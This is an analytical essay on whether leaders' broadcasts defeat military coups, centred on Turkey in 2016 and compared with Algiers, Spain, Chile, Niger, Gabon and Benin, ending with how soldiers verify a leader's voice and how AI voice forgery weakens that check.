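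The plotters understood the danger of private television but were slow to act on it. "Privately owned TV stations must be silenced," a colonel wrote at about the time of the TRT declaration. Others proposed air strikes on the channels, or tank fire at the antennas on Çamlıca hill. Earlier they had seized Istanbul's disaster coordination centre, apparently believing they could cut off broadcasts from there. Aircraft bombed the Türksat satellite station and killed two people, but private channels stayed on air. By the time soldiers stopped CNN Türk, almost three hours had passed since the president's call, and other channels had repeated it many times. Viewers then saw an empty studio and heard shots and scuffling, which is very unlikely to have made the plotters look as if they were restoring order.

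Social media helped less at first than people later supposed. The monitoring group Turkey Blocks, quoted by The Daily Dot (2016), reported a block on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube from 22:50, though Twitter thought its traffic was only being slowed. OONI's *Internet Access Disruption in Turkey* (2016) presents measurements from devices on Turkish networks, starting at 00:30, just after the call began. They show Twitter failing on several networks, then returning on the largest at about 01:00 and on others at different times. So Esen and Gumuscu are wrong to say that social media remained unrestricted that night.

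The government itself seems to have ordered the restrictions, as it usually did after bombings and scandals. According to the University of Birmingham, the government's internet authority emailed providers at 01:35 asking them to lift the bans "urgently". The founder of Turkey Blocks told DW that the block lasted a little under two hours, compared with an average of 12 to 14 hours for earlier ones. *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey* argues that such blocks mainly affect AKP supporters, because the party's opponents are more likely to know how to get round them. If so, the block mainly hindered the people the government most needed in the first part of the night.

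Once the block ended, Erdoğan's staff sent appeals on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp and directly to mobile phones, and mobile operators gave their customers free data. The plotters could have interrupted the appeals by taking over the mobile networks, but they relied on those networks for their own WhatsApp group.

Mosques were harder for the plotters to silence. After the call, officials of the Diyanet, the state body that runs them, told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to recite the *sela*, a prayer that traditionally announces a death. Most recited it over their loudspeakers, and many urged people to defend the government. Unlike a text message, a loudspeaker also lets listeners know that their neighbors can hear the same thing. A major in the plotters' WhatsApp group demanded that someone stop the mosques, and Bellingcat thinks the plotters silenced one. They could probably have prevented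 the rest only by seizing the Diyanet's leaders before the order went out.

### Asking civilians to go outside

Erdoğan blamed the coup on a minority within the army that was loyal to Gülen. Like de Gaulle's "quartet of retired generals", this made the plotters sound isolated, including to any officers watching. But he directed his request to the public, asking people to gather in squares and at airports. He said he would join them and that "there is no power higher than the power of the people."

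Turks who answered Erdoğan's appeal had to go out at night and stand in front of tanks, and the first to arrive faced the greatest risk. Obeying de Gaulle had mostly meant staying put. Michel Debré had asked Parisians to do something similar to what Erdoğan asked, but the paratroopers expected in 1961 never landed, whereas soldiers were already in Istanbul and opened fire.

The channels that carried the call also showed crowds already in the streets, which made it easier for others to join them. Healy thinks live video online also helped make the resistance common knowledge.

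The plotters' messages show that the crowds obstructed the soldiers. Units repeatedly asked for helicopters and armoured vehicles, and reinforcements couldn't get through. In Sakarya, a lieutenant colonel at the governor's office reported that the police and the crowd had joined forces. When a colleague told him to crush them, he answered that his men could hit three or five people but couldn't stop the rest from coming in. Civilians overran the building at about 01:26 and within ten minutes had persuaded his soldiers to leave.

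The crowds also showed undecided officers that joining the coup would probably mean killing civilians and could well mean losing. Esen and Gumuscu say this "possibly" kept many cautious officers out of it. That is difficult to check, because officers who stayed at home left no messages explaining why. Some soldiers gave up their weapons rather than shoot. Many were conscripts who had left barracks believing they were on an exercise.

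Local governments helped private citizens block the roads. Towns run by the AKP parked lorries and earthmovers across the gates of barracks, beginning in the western city of Uşak, and local authorities in Istanbul reportedly used 6,000 vehicles. A trade association claimed to have sent out 20,000 machines across the country in answer to Erdoğan's call. These figures come from Turkish newspapers, and the association had an incentive to give a high number. Whatever their number, vehicles parked outside a barracks could stop tanks regardless of what the tank commanders believed about the president.

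### Who went out, and when

If the president's video call brought people onto the streets, few should have gone out before it. The best data on this are in *The July 15th Coup Attempt* (2016), by the polling company KONDA. On 6 and 7 August, KONDA interviewed 2,676 people face to face in 27 provinces and asked whether they had taken to the streets and, if so, whether they went before or after the president's appeal.

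| Party supported | Went out before the call | Went out after it, the same night |
|---|---|---|
| AKP (governing) | 14% | 39% |
| MHP (nationalist) | 24% | 25% |
| CHP (secular, main opposition) | 9% | 11% |
| HDP (mainly Kurdish) | 6% | 4% |
| All respondents | 13% | 27% |

About a third of those who said they went out that night had gone before Erdoğan spoke, so the call didn't start the resistance, but the figures suggest it enlarged it. After the call, the numbers going out nearly tripled among Erdoğan's own voters and hardly changed among everyone else's. If more people had gone out later only because the rest of the night was longer or because they had just heard the news, the numbers should have risen for every party. The MHP figures, though, are based on only about two hundred people.

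The increase among AKP voters can't all be due to the call. The mosques and the party's text messages reached the same people soon afterwards, and the survey can't separate these influences. AKP voters also had a motive to remember responding to their president's appeal.

KONDA itself warns that the survey's totals are impossible. They would mean that 20 to 25 million people were on the streets that night. *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey* says that the crowds did not exceed a few thousand in each city. That seems low for Istanbul, where a colonel counted 3,000 to 4,000 people outside the AKP's office alone, but the survey's totals are clearly much further from the truth. Comparisons between parties are reliable only if supporters of each exaggerated about equally, but supporters of the winning side probably exaggerated more.

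On 26 July KONDA had also interviewed 1,875 people at rallies in three Istanbul squares. Of these, 27 percent said they had first gone out before the call, 53 percent after it that night, and 21 percent on a later day. The national survey found almost the same split among people who went out. The similarity shows that people answered the question consistently, but both surveys rely on memories of a night that was already becoming a national legend. The Istanbul survey also missed anyone who went out once and stayed away from the rallies.

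Esen and Gumuscu use the Istanbul survey to argue that the AKP's organization was already active before the call. Of those who went out before it, 83 percent had voted for the AKP, compared with 90 percent of those who went out afterward. They also report that 57 percent of the early group were party members, but KONDA's August report gives 6 percent, so the membership figure isn't reliable enough to use.

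The paper's best example of party organization comes from the head of the AKP office in Mamak, a district of Ankara. He said that local officials met within fifteen minutes of the first news and contacted 105,000 members by text message and social media within half an hour. Thousands of people then blocked the gate of the army base, and its tanks never got out. He was describing his own success, but if he is roughly right, the party in Mamak had mobilized well before Erdoğan found a working connection.

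*15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi* draws on 146 long interviews conducted in nine squares between 18 and 24 July. Most people in those squares supported the AKP or the nationalists. The interviews help explain why people went, but not how many went because of the call, because there was no comparison group of people who had heard the same appeal and stayed at home.

In KONDA's national survey, 65 percent of people first learned of the coup from television, 20 percent from friends or acquaintances, 9 percent from social media and 2 percent from a mosque. The low figure for social media fits Singh's doubts about it. But these figures don't measure who saw the call. Only about 5 percent named Erdoğan's appearance as the most significant event or image of the night, and nearly as many named the TRT declaration.

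The numbers for Twitter are large but provide little evidence of what happened in the streets. Esen and Gumuscu report half a million tweets with anti-coup hashtags between midnight and 4 a.m. *The Role that the Media Played* counts almost 35 million tweets over three days and says that they reached 15 billion people, about twice the world's population. Such totals presumably count the same reader many times, and they include people abroad who couldn't have joined the resistance in the streets.

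### Was the coup failing anyway?

Esen and Gumuscu argue that the plotters lost the battle for the media and then lost momentum when the public came out against them. They also consider the opposition parties' response important. The plotters reportedly phoned the headquarters of the CHP and the MHP to say that the army was acting under orders from its high command, but neither party joined them. The CHP's leader heard of the coup at about eleven, as his plane was landing in Istanbul, and told a senior AKP politician on board that he opposed it. This was well over an hour before Erdoğan's video call. All the parties in parliament later condemned the coup, so an officer who disliked Erdoğan could not expect support even from Erdoğan's opponents.

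The coup may have failed largely because it began too early. In the official account, the plotters had planned to move at three in the morning but started earlier because they thought they had been discovered. The head of the intelligence service had learned of a plot at about four that afternoon. The WhatsApp messages fit a rushed start. Officers were still exchanging telephone numbers after the tanks had left, and their columns got stuck in Friday-night traffic.

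The coup's early start also helped Erdoğan's call, so the two explanations for the coup's failure are compatible. At half past midnight, millions of people were awake and watching television. A call at four or five in the morning would have reached far fewer, and commandos might have found Erdoğan asleep.

The plotters were also fairly junior. Esen and Gumuscu describe most of them as brigadiers and colonels, and concede that we can't know how the coup would have gone under more senior officers. The government soon arrested 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals, or 42 percent. That share is hard to reconcile with Erdoğan's description of the plotters as a small minority, but an arrest in those weeks was weak evidence of guilt.

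Because the plotters lacked rank, they told other units that their orders came from the General Staff. They were holding its chief, Hulusi Akar, prisoner at an air base, and the claim worked only while soldiers didn't know that. At one point a lieutenant colonel complained that reports of Akar's arrest were spreading online and affecting his men, and asked whether anyone could do something about it.

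The plotters never caught Dündar, and they kept mentioning him in their messages all night. He was phoning units by 22:17, more than two hours before Erdoğan's call, and the plotters told one another not to answer. One major tried to lure him to a military school by pretending to have lost control of a subordinate. Dündar's public statement probably meant more to officers in Istanbul than the president's did, since he was their commander and they could see that he was free. The plotters mentioned his statement and the prime minister's in their message group. According to Bellingcat, nobody there mentioned Erdoğan's call, though its effects on the streets were soon obvious.

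Other commanders refused too. The head of the 2nd Corps would not send troops, even when the plotters told him that the order came from the General Staff. The headquarters of the Aegean Army told its units to move only on its orders. The commander of the 66th Brigade told his men to withdraw, and a rebel colonel announced that he had taken over. These messages seem to date from around one in the morning, so the commanders may have heard the president first. But the men giving them orders ranked below them, so they didn't need his speech to refuse.

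The police resisted the coup more as the night went on. In the first hour or so, the plotters found officers on the bridges and at the airport cooperative. After Yıldırım's statement and Erdoğan's call, the police used buses and lorries to jam the roads, and they arrested the commander of a battalion on its way from Lüleburgaz in Thrace. Either the statement or the call could have made them more willing to resist. The plotters may also have overestimated their early success, because officers who complied with soldiers in tanks had not necessarily changed sides.

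The failure to capture Erdoğan mattered largely because it left him able to speak, though it is sometimes treated as a separate cause. Rumours were already circulating that he had fled or died. Viewers could see that he was alive and hear him answer Fırat's questions, which was good evidence in 2016 that the caller was really the president. The call didn't make him look powerful, and Healy remarks that if the coup had succeeded, people would have remembered a desperate little man on a tiny screen.

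The refusals of Dündar and other commanders would probably have defeated the coup eventually. The crowds sped up its defeat, and Erdoğan's call seems to have made them much larger. Without the crowds, rebel and loyal units might have fought each other for Istanbul.

### The dead and the official account

Esen and Gumuscu report that 173 civilians, 62 police officers and 5 soldiers who opposed the coup were killed, 240 people in all, and that more than two thousand were wounded. The prime minister said 36 soldiers on the plotters' side also died. Later official counts are higher, and Daily Sabah (2019), a pro-government newspaper, cites prosecutors as saying 251 people were killed. Most of the dead were civilians, and many had gone out to resist, though nobody knows how many would have stayed at home without the call.

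Much of the official account comes from people who gained from it. Erdoğan called the coup "a gift from God", and by early October his government had suspended or dismissed more than 100,000 officials. Before the end of July, the cover of the Daily Sabah Centre for Policy Studies' *July 15* (2016) already called the coup attempt Gülenist. Gülen denied any part in it. Akar's testimony and several officers' confessions implicate his movement, and Esen and Gumuscu take this evidence seriously. But Amnesty International said detainees were being beaten and tortured, which makes the confessions harder to trust.

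The official timeline also has a gap. If the intelligence chief knew of a plot at four in the afternoon, it is odd that the heads of the air force and navy were at weddings that evening and that Erdoğan, by his own account, first heard of the coup from a relative. In KONDA's survey, 15 percent of respondents thought someone had staged the coup or deliberately let it happen.

Alliance for Shared Values' *July 15 A Genuine Attempt for a Synthetic Coup* (2020) encourages this suspicion, stressing that the plotters were incompetent and captured neither Erdoğan nor any top member of his government. The group has links to Gülen, so it has as much at stake in the question as the government does. Incompetence is also common in failed coups, as the generals in Algiers showed. The plotters' messages make a wholly staged coup very hard to believe, because these men were shooting people, begging for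 helicopters and, by morning, asking one another whether to run. The messages don't show how much the government knew that afternoon.

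## Did the broadcasts defeat the coups?

Naunihal Singh told On the Media that Spain's King Juan Carlos went on television in his uniform and that "it was with that broadcast that he defeated the coup."

Saying that a broadcast defeated a coup could mean that it caused the failure, so the plotters would have won if the leader had kept silent. It could also mean that the broadcast hastened the failure of a coup that would have collapsed anyway, but later and perhaps with more deaths. Or the broadcast may only have announced a failure that would have come just as soon without it. The order of events helps to separate these possibilities, since a broadcast can't explain why troops refused to join the coup before it aired.

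| | Algiers, 1961 | Spain, 1981 | Turkey, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Conscripts and officers in Algeria, and the French public | The public, and officers below the captains general | Civilians |
| Channel | Radio, often on portable sets, and television | State television, after hours of telephone calls and a written order | A video call shown on a private news channel |
| Time since the coup began | About 41 hours | Almost 7 hours | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
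| Request | Disobey the plotters and use "all means" to stop them | Stay calm, and take no military measure without the Joint Chiefs' approval | Gather in squares and at airports |
| Who had already refused | The commander in Oran (the navy was neutral) | The captains general of Madrid and two other regions | The commanders of the First and Second Armies |

The times run from the capture of central Algiers, Antonio Tejero's entry into the Spanish parliament and the closing of the Bosphorus bridges.

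In each country, commanders with troops had refused to back the plotters before the leader went on the air, so none of the three messages stopped a coup by itself. How quickly the leader spoke doesn't explain much either. De Gaulle took about fifteen times as long as Erdoğan to go on the air, but far fewer people died in Algiers than in Turkey.

The evidence from Algiers and Turkey best supports the claim that the broadcasts hastened the coups' failure. Maurice Challe had found few units he could rely on before de Gaulle spoke, but the waverers quickly turned against the coup afterwards. Erdoğan's call seems to have enlarged crowds that were already forming.

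In Spain, the king's private messages probably mattered more than his television broadcast. The plot depended on his blessing, which he refused by telephone early in the evening, when he also refused to let Alfonso Armada come to the palace. These refusals may well have caused the coup to fail. By the time the king appeared on television, the captains general knew he opposed the coup, so the broadcast at most ended it sooner. Singh is probably right that the king defeated the coup, but overstates the broadcast's role.

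Some rival explanations also concern communication. RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* attributes the Turkish failure to the plotters' lack of a communications strategy and their unclear political aims. If so, Erdoğan's call worked partly because it had little competition. Esen and Gumuscu stress that the governing party could draw on public and private resources and controlled much of the media, which helped it mobilize people. The same call might have been much less effective from a president without such a party.

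A broadcast to civilians can help defeat a coup only if civilians can affect the outcome. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's book, Singh thinks they can't unless they can influence officers, and that demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup. Orbach thinks the Turkish crowds are a reason to re-examine this. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) criticizes most of the literature on coups for ignoring civil resistance and concentrating on palace intrigues and leaders' personalities. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to studies of famous speeches. In Turkey, some of those who blocked the roads had gone out before the president spoke.

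### When neither the refusals nor the speech would be enough

It can also be a mistake to ask whether the earlier refusals or the speech defeated the coup. In the example of the ten commanders, an officer who learned that three colleagues had refused still complied, because the coup's chance of success was 0.66.

Suppose instead that nobody has refused, but a speech lowers his estimate of each colleague's probability of complying from 0.8 to 0.7. The coup's chance is then 0.90, and again he complies. With both the refusals and the speech, the coup needs five of the remaining six commanders. Its chance is 0.7^6 + 6 × 0.7^5 × 0.3, or 0.42, which is less than even, so he stays out. In this example, the coup fails only if there are both refusals and a speech.

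Something like this may have happened in Algiers. De Gaulle's description of an isolated "quartet" would have been much less believable if Oran had already joined.

Messages come closer to explaining the failure of the Soviet coup of August 1991, because the plotters had most of the force. They held Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, captive, and Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, opposed them in public. In Singh's account, as Orbach retells it, Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and they called off the attack on the Russian parliament at the last moment. Beth Rabinowitz, writing in The Strategy Bridge, is sceptical of much of Singh's evidence but finds his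 analysis of this case compelling, because the coup failed even though the top of the military supported it.

Yeltsin succeeded through a campaign that lasted days, though, and crowds protected the parliament throughout. His success shows that beliefs can defeat a stronger force, but it's weaker evidence that one address by a head of state can.

### Leaders who spoke and still fell

President Salvador Allende of Chile had most of de Gaulle's advantages. On 11 September 1973 he was free and legally in office, and he was on the radio within about two hours of the navy's revolt in the port of Valparaíso. In his first broadcast, at about eight in the morning, he said he hoped that soldiers would defend the government they had sworn to uphold, and he asked workers to stay alert at their workplaces. He made his last broadcast shortly after nine on Radio Magallanes, after the air force had attacked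 the transmitters of two other friendly stations. In it he refused to resign and told the people to defend themselves but not to sacrifice themselves.

Allende had no commanders left to win over. General Augusto Pinochet, whom he had put in charge of the army less than three weeks earlier, had joined the plot, as had the head of the air force. Other plotters had pushed aside the commanders of the navy and the national police. The ousted police commander came to the palace to support Allende, but most of the force no longer obeyed him. An officer listening to Radio Magallanes could also hear the junta's proclamation in the name of all four services, and in this case the junta did control all four. Aircraft bombed the palace at about noon, and Allende died there that afternoon.

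King Constantine II of Greece had generals on his side when he flew to the north of the country in December 1967 to overthrow the colonels who had seized power in April. He was an unusual case of a recognized authority by then, because he had sworn in the government he was now trying to remove by force. Middle-ranking officers loyal to the junta arrested several of his generals, and he left for Rome the next morning.

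King Constantine's appeal went out on the weak provincial transmitter that Edward Luttwak describes. With a stronger one, more majors and captains might have heard that their generals had royal orders. That might not have changed much, since many of these officers owed their position to the junta. Constantine relied on senior officers whose subordinates could arrest them, whereas de Gaulle had spoken directly to the troops under officers he distrusted.

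On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard of Niger, under General Abdourahamane Tiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum at his residence. The presidency announced on social media that the army was ready to attack the guard if it didn't back down, but no attack came. The next morning Bazoum, still detained, posted on X that Nigeriens who loved democracy would protect what they had won. Later that day the army's command sided with the plotters, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces.

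This is almost exactly what Singh's theory predicts of officers who fear civil war above all. Bazoum's post showed that he was alive and could still communicate, but it gave officers no order to follow. The earlier threat may have hurt him too, because once the army had failed to carry it out, every officer could see that the others were unwilling to fight.

A month later, in Gabon, officers went on television to annul an election that President Ali Bongo had just officially won. Bongo appeared in a video from house arrest, speaking English, though Gabon's official language is French. He said that he didn't know what was happening and asked his friends around the world to "make noise". He gave soldiers no instructions, and people in the capital were out celebrating his removal. The head of his republican guard became the new ruler.

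Bongo's video message probably helped the plotters by confirming their claim that they held him. An undecided commander who saw it would have had more reason to expect others to accept the coup.

### Benin, 2025, and Niger, 2026

In Benin, the plotters took the television station and hardly anyone joined them. On the morning of 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon and appointed Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri to lead a military committee. They claimed success and named a leader, as Singh advises. According to Jamiu's *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (2025), they also complained that the government had neglected soldiers killed in the north. The television signal was then cut off. DW's *Benin* (2025) quotes a source who told the news agency AFP that the plotters were "a small group of people who only control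 the television".

The interior minister, Alassane Seidou, gave the government's first full answer in a Facebook video. He said that a small group had mutinied and that the armed forces had stayed loyal. According to *Benin interior minister says military coup attempt foiled by loyalist troops* (Fouda, 2025), there had still been no official news of President Talon since gunfire near his residence early that morning. An officer who doubted the minister could reasonably have asked why the president wasn't speaking for himself. Later that day, Talon told people on state television that everything was under control and that they could go about their activities "starting this very evening".

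By then the fighting was largely settled. Sahara Reporters' *President Talon Reveals How Benin Republic Foiled December 7 Coup* (2025) reports the account Talon gave at a press conference eleven days later. He said that in the first minutes, callers from barracks around the country asked the general staff and the commander of the republican guard whether they should send troops to Cotonou, where the president lives. Loyal soldiers disabled one of the plotters' armoured vehicles outside the television station, and the plotters retreated to their camp with the remaining vehicles. Soldiers inside the camp called to say they were not involved.

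Around noon the government discussed an air strike with Nigeria, because Benin had no aircraft that could hit a few armoured vehicles without endangering the neighbourhood. Nigeria sent aircraft and troops, and the West African bloc ECOWAS deployed a standby force. James Barnett, a researcher in Lagos, told Jamiu that Nigeria had only a short time to help.

Talon has an obvious interest in saying that the whole army was loyal from the start, and he denied that it was really a coup. But the telephone calls are believable, since Spain's captains general also spent their evening ringing one another. In Benin the callers seem to have heard the same answer everywhere. On this evidence, Talon's address only announced that the coup had failed. Seidou's video came early enough to have helped defeat it, but nobody has shown that the video changed any unit's behaviour.

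Niger's coup attempt of 29 August 2026 was against Tiani, the general who had deposed Bazoum. Shooting began at about one in the morning. Mutinous soldiers attacked an air base in the capital, tried to enter the presidential palace and blocked access to the national television station. According to Ehigiator (2026), in *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace*, the station was off the air for just over an hour and came back at around ten. The presidential guard drove the mutineers from the palace and, with Russian help, retook the base. The military had asked people on social media to stay calm and not to share unverified information. A presenter then read a statement by the defence minister, Salifou Mody, saying that the security forces had "gradually" regained control.

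The mutineers don't seem to have announced a takeover, so Mody had no rival claim to contradict. Like Talon, he was reporting what soldiers had already done.

Niger shows that a recognized authority need not be a lawful one. allAfrica's *Nigerien Govt Says Situation 'Calm' After Soldiers' Mutiny* (2026) reports that Bazoum was democratically elected and that Tiani seized power from him. Bazoum's lawful claim to office did not save him in 2023, and Tiani survived the 2026 mutiny without one. The presidential guard was on the winning side both times. Tiani had commanded it for years before he used it against Bazoum, and by 2026 he had run the country for three more, long enough for soldiers to get used to taking his orders.

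Legality may still matter. Tiani had armed men around him and Russian forces to help, so soldiers may have obeyed him because he was strong rather than because they thought him entitled to command. An African diplomat described the guard to AFP as loyal "for now". Legality can also bring in outsiders. It helped Talon in Benin because foreign governments acted on it quickly, and ECOWAS sent troops expressly to preserve constitutional order. ECOWAS had also threatened to intervene for Bazoum in 2023, but Barnett says that Niger's junta had little reason to believe the threat because Nigeria's military was overstretched.

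### What the statistics can tell us

Singh finds that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leaders. His data cover 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He divides the plotters into top, middle and bottom ranks. The top are usually generals, the middle are majors and colonels who command the fighting units, and the bottom are captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers. The middle and bottom ranks together led 197 of the attempts.

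Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in newer data covering 1950 to 2017. They separate "elite officers", who already belong to the political leadership, from "combat officers", who don't. Their totals and success rates imply these numbers:

| Leaders of the coup | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
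| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

The categories of elite coups and combat officers' coups don't match rank exactly. Colonel Nasser's 1954 coup in Egypt counts as an elite coup because he belonged to the ruling junta. Of the combat officers' coups, 49 had a general among the plotters. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days, rather than the seven that Powell and Thyne require.

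Most of the plotters in the coups that prompted the three famous broadcasts were outsiders. The generals in Algiers had retired, and the Turkish officers were mainly brigadiers and colonels. Armada, the Spanish army's deputy chief of staff, is a borderline case. If all three coups belonged to the group with a 29 percent success rate, the probability that all three would fail is 0.71 cubed, or about 36 percent, which is high enough that the failures need no special explanation. The calculation is rough, since some coups in the group presumably failed partly because a leader spoke.

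Rank is also weak evidence about the effect of messages, since generals may succeed because they bluff better or just because they have more troops. Sutton notes that Singh's statistical case rests on only two correlates, rank and the outcomes of past coups. Capozza's *When Coups Win* reports that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower, which is evidence against the troop explanation. Capozza's model gives weight to command and closeness to the ruler, as well as to arms.

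The second correlate is also hard to interpret. Singh argues that past failures make officers doubt the next attempt. Rabinowitz replies in The Strategy Bridge that officers could easily blame those failures on incompetent predecessors, especially if they respect the new leader. Junior officers can also succeed. They overthrew the Turkish government in 1960, though attempts outside the chain of command failed there in 1962, 1963 and 2016.

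Some quantitative evidence shows that, among dictatorships, coup attempts are rarer where the government controls the media tightly, and those that happen are less likely to succeed. The second effect comes mainly from coups that aim to replace the whole regime rather than just its leader. This seems to conflict with the idea that an independent station hurts plotters, as CNN Türk did, but both could be true. A dictator's media may be hard for plotters to capture, while an independent station may help a leader who has lost control of his own. The evidence also concerns control of the media before a coup, not the effect of a speech during one. Testing that effect would require data from hundreds of coups on whether the leader spoke, when, and who heard the speech.

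### Which speeches we remember

Even with such data, comparing coups in which the leader spoke with coups in which he didn't would exaggerate the effect of speaking, because plotters who fail to silence him are likely to make other mistakes too. The Turkish plotters, for example, missed Erdoğan at his hotel and also got their columns stuck in traffic. Suppose that speeches make no difference, and that skilled plotters launch 50 coups, silence the leader every time and win 40, while clumsy plotters launch another 50, let him speak every time and win 15. Coups would still succeed 80 percent of the time when the leader is silent and 30 percent when he speaks.

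Selective memory also makes the broadcasts look more effective than they were. De Gaulle's address and Juan Carlos's are famous partly because the coups failed, and each government had good reason to celebrate them afterwards. Suppose leaders speak during 40 coups and survive half of them. If people remember three-quarters of the survivors' speeches and a quarter of the others, they will remember 15 successes and 5 failures. Leaders who spoke will seem to have survived 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. People do remember Allende's last speech even though the coup against him succeeded, but they remember it as a farewell, and few would list it among attempts to stop a coup.

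Capozza argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so a success rate of about one-half reflects the risk they will accept, and we can learn little from it about the regimes they attack. This could explain why the rate has barely changed while attempts have fallen from about 12 a year in the 1960s to three or fewer by 2016, according to On the Media. Rates do differ between countries. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists 20 attempts in Argentina, of which 7 succeeded, and 13 in Haiti, of which 9 did, but with so few attempts, some of the difference may be luck.

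If Capozza is right, a leader who is very good at rallying the army will face few coups while he is free to speak, because plotters will either give up or wait until they can capture him. Orbach describes a society of Japanese officers in the early 1930s that twice dropped its plans when senior generals turned against them. The usual counts of failed coups leave out abandoned plots like these and so miss some of the cases in which a recognized authority mattered most.

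Hindsight also distorts judgments of the plotters. DW's *Coup failure* warns against concluding that the Turkish coup was sloppy just because it failed, since taking over a country that large is hard. If Erdoğan had been asleep when the commandos arrived, analysts might now be praising the plotters' timing.

The best evidence would come from coups in which chance decided whether the leader could speak. The coup attempt in Turkey comes fairly close, because a satellite link failed during Erdoğan's first statement and a telephone connection held during his second. But this is only one case, and we don't know what would have happened if the telephone connection had failed too.

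### Conditions for a broadcast to matter

With that caution, a comparison of these cases supports a few conditions under which a rival broadcast can help to defeat a coup.

1. The leader is out of the plotters' hands and can show it. Erdoğan's call met this condition, whereas Bongo's video confirmed that he was a prisoner.
2. Some commanders with troops have refused to join or are still undecided. De Gaulle had Oran and a wavering Constantine. Allende had nobody, and nothing he said on Radio Magallanes could make up for that.
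3. The message travels on a channel that the plotters can't silence in time, and soldiers know that other soldiers are hearing it. Radio Monte-Carlo did this for the conscripts in Algeria, but King Constantine's transmitter reached too few people.
4. The soldiers who matter already take orders from the speaker. Most Spanish captains general spoke of obeying the king. Bazoum's legal title didn't hold his own guard, and Tiani later kept the same guard's loyalty without one.
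5. The audience can do what the speaker asks. A conscript in Algeria could obey de Gaulle by staying where he was, and Erdoğan's supporters were numerous enough to block a road. Bazoum's post gave his supporters nothing definite to do.
6. The leader speaks before the officers have settled on a winner. De Gaulle could afford to wait 41 hours because much of the army in Algeria was still undecided. In Niger in 2023, the army's command chose the plotters within about a day, and after that Bazoum's messages had little chance.
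7. Someone is able to confront the plotters if they don't give up. In Benin, loyal troops and Nigerian aircraft did this before the president spoke, and they might have succeeded if he had said nothing.

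## How listeners know that a leader's message is genuine, and what AI forgery changes

A leader who has avoided capture still has to convince soldiers that the voice they hear is his and that nobody is forcing him to speak. Convincing them used to be fairly easy, because few people could imitate a well-known voice and hardly anyone could fake a video of a president in an evening. AI has made both kinds of forgery much easier.

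### Major Remer's telephone call

On 20 July 1944 a bomb exploded at Adolf Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and the officers behind it tried to seize Berlin. They relied on the city's guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer. His report, written two days later, is published in Remer and Schlee (1954), *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* ("From the files of 20 July"). General Paul von Hase, the military commandant of Berlin, told Remer that Hitler had had an accident and that the army had taken over executive power. He ordered Remer to seal off the government district and let nobody through, not even generals or ministers.

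Remer obeyed, and his men had closed off the district by half past six. But he was uneasy. He never received a written order and saw only some typed sheets on Hase's desk, from a distance. He overheard a quiet conversation about arresting Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. A lieutenant colonel who had come along to help him also told Remer not to think of him as a spy, an idea that hadn't occurred to Remer until then.

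Remer's friend Lieutenant Hagen, who worked with the propaganda ministry, had been lecturing the battalion's sergeants on politics that afternoon. According to Hagen (1955), in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, it bothered him that nobody had put a name to the new government. He also thought he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin in full uniform. (He later wrote of the "supposed" field marshal, so he may have reached the right conclusion partly by mistake.)

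With Remer's agreement, Hagen took a motorcycle to Goebbels, who knew about the bomb but not about the coup. Goebbels asked whether Remer could be trusted, and Hagen said he would stake his life on it. Hagen then sent Remer a message that Hitler was alive and that Goebbels wanted to see him. If Remer didn't come within twenty minutes, Hagen would assume that the plotters were holding him and have the SS storm Hase's headquarters. Remer arrived with two minutes to spare.

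Goebbels said he had spoken to Hitler by telephone only minutes earlier, and he let Remer do the same. Hitler told Remer he was unhurt and asked whether Remer recognized his voice. Remer said yes. Hitler put him under his direct command and ordered him to crush all resistance. Remer assembled his battalion in Goebbels's garden, had one company surround Hase's headquarters, and later sent another to the building where the plotters were directing the coup.

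Remer had good reason to exaggerate his early doubts, since the regime was hunting for accomplices. He says that Hase forbade him to see Goebbels and that he went anyway. In October, Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann noted trial evidence that Remer had at first been willing to carry out all his orders and had gone to Goebbels only with Hase's permission. This casts doubt on Remer's boldness but not on the telephone call, which Hagen also mentions.

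### What Remer had to go on

Remer knew Hitler's voice, having received a decoration from him in person the year before. The man on the telephone answered him and spoke of an attack only a few hours old, so it couldn't have been an old recording. Remer also had Goebbels's word and, before that, the word of Hagen, who had gone to find out for himself and had vouched for Remer and Goebbels to each other.

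Hitler's question about his voice was a poor test by modern standards, because a good mimic would have passed it. An AI system can now copy a voice from a short recording and hold a conversation in it, and its operator can supply the day's news. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to at least three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable that American newspapers reported that July. The attempts were cheap but apparently failed.

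AI has done less to weaken the kind of evidence that Remer got from Hagen, a friend who came back in person. A forger can imitate Hagen's voice but not his physical presence. Calling back also remains a good check. In 1981 King Juan Carlos told the general in Zaragoza to contact him if he doubted any order. An officer who calls a number he already has will usually reach the real leader instead of an impostor, unless the plotters control the telephone exchange.

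Remer's proof had another weakness, unrelated to forgery. He had heard Hitler, but other officers had only Remer's word for it. When his adjutant tried to win over the commander of an armoured unit in the Tiergarten, a colonel had already been there and threatened to shoot anyone who didn't follow a different general's orders. News of Remer's personal order from Hitler didn't impress the colonel. Remer needed another officer to go and check before he learned that the armoured forces were on Hitler's side.

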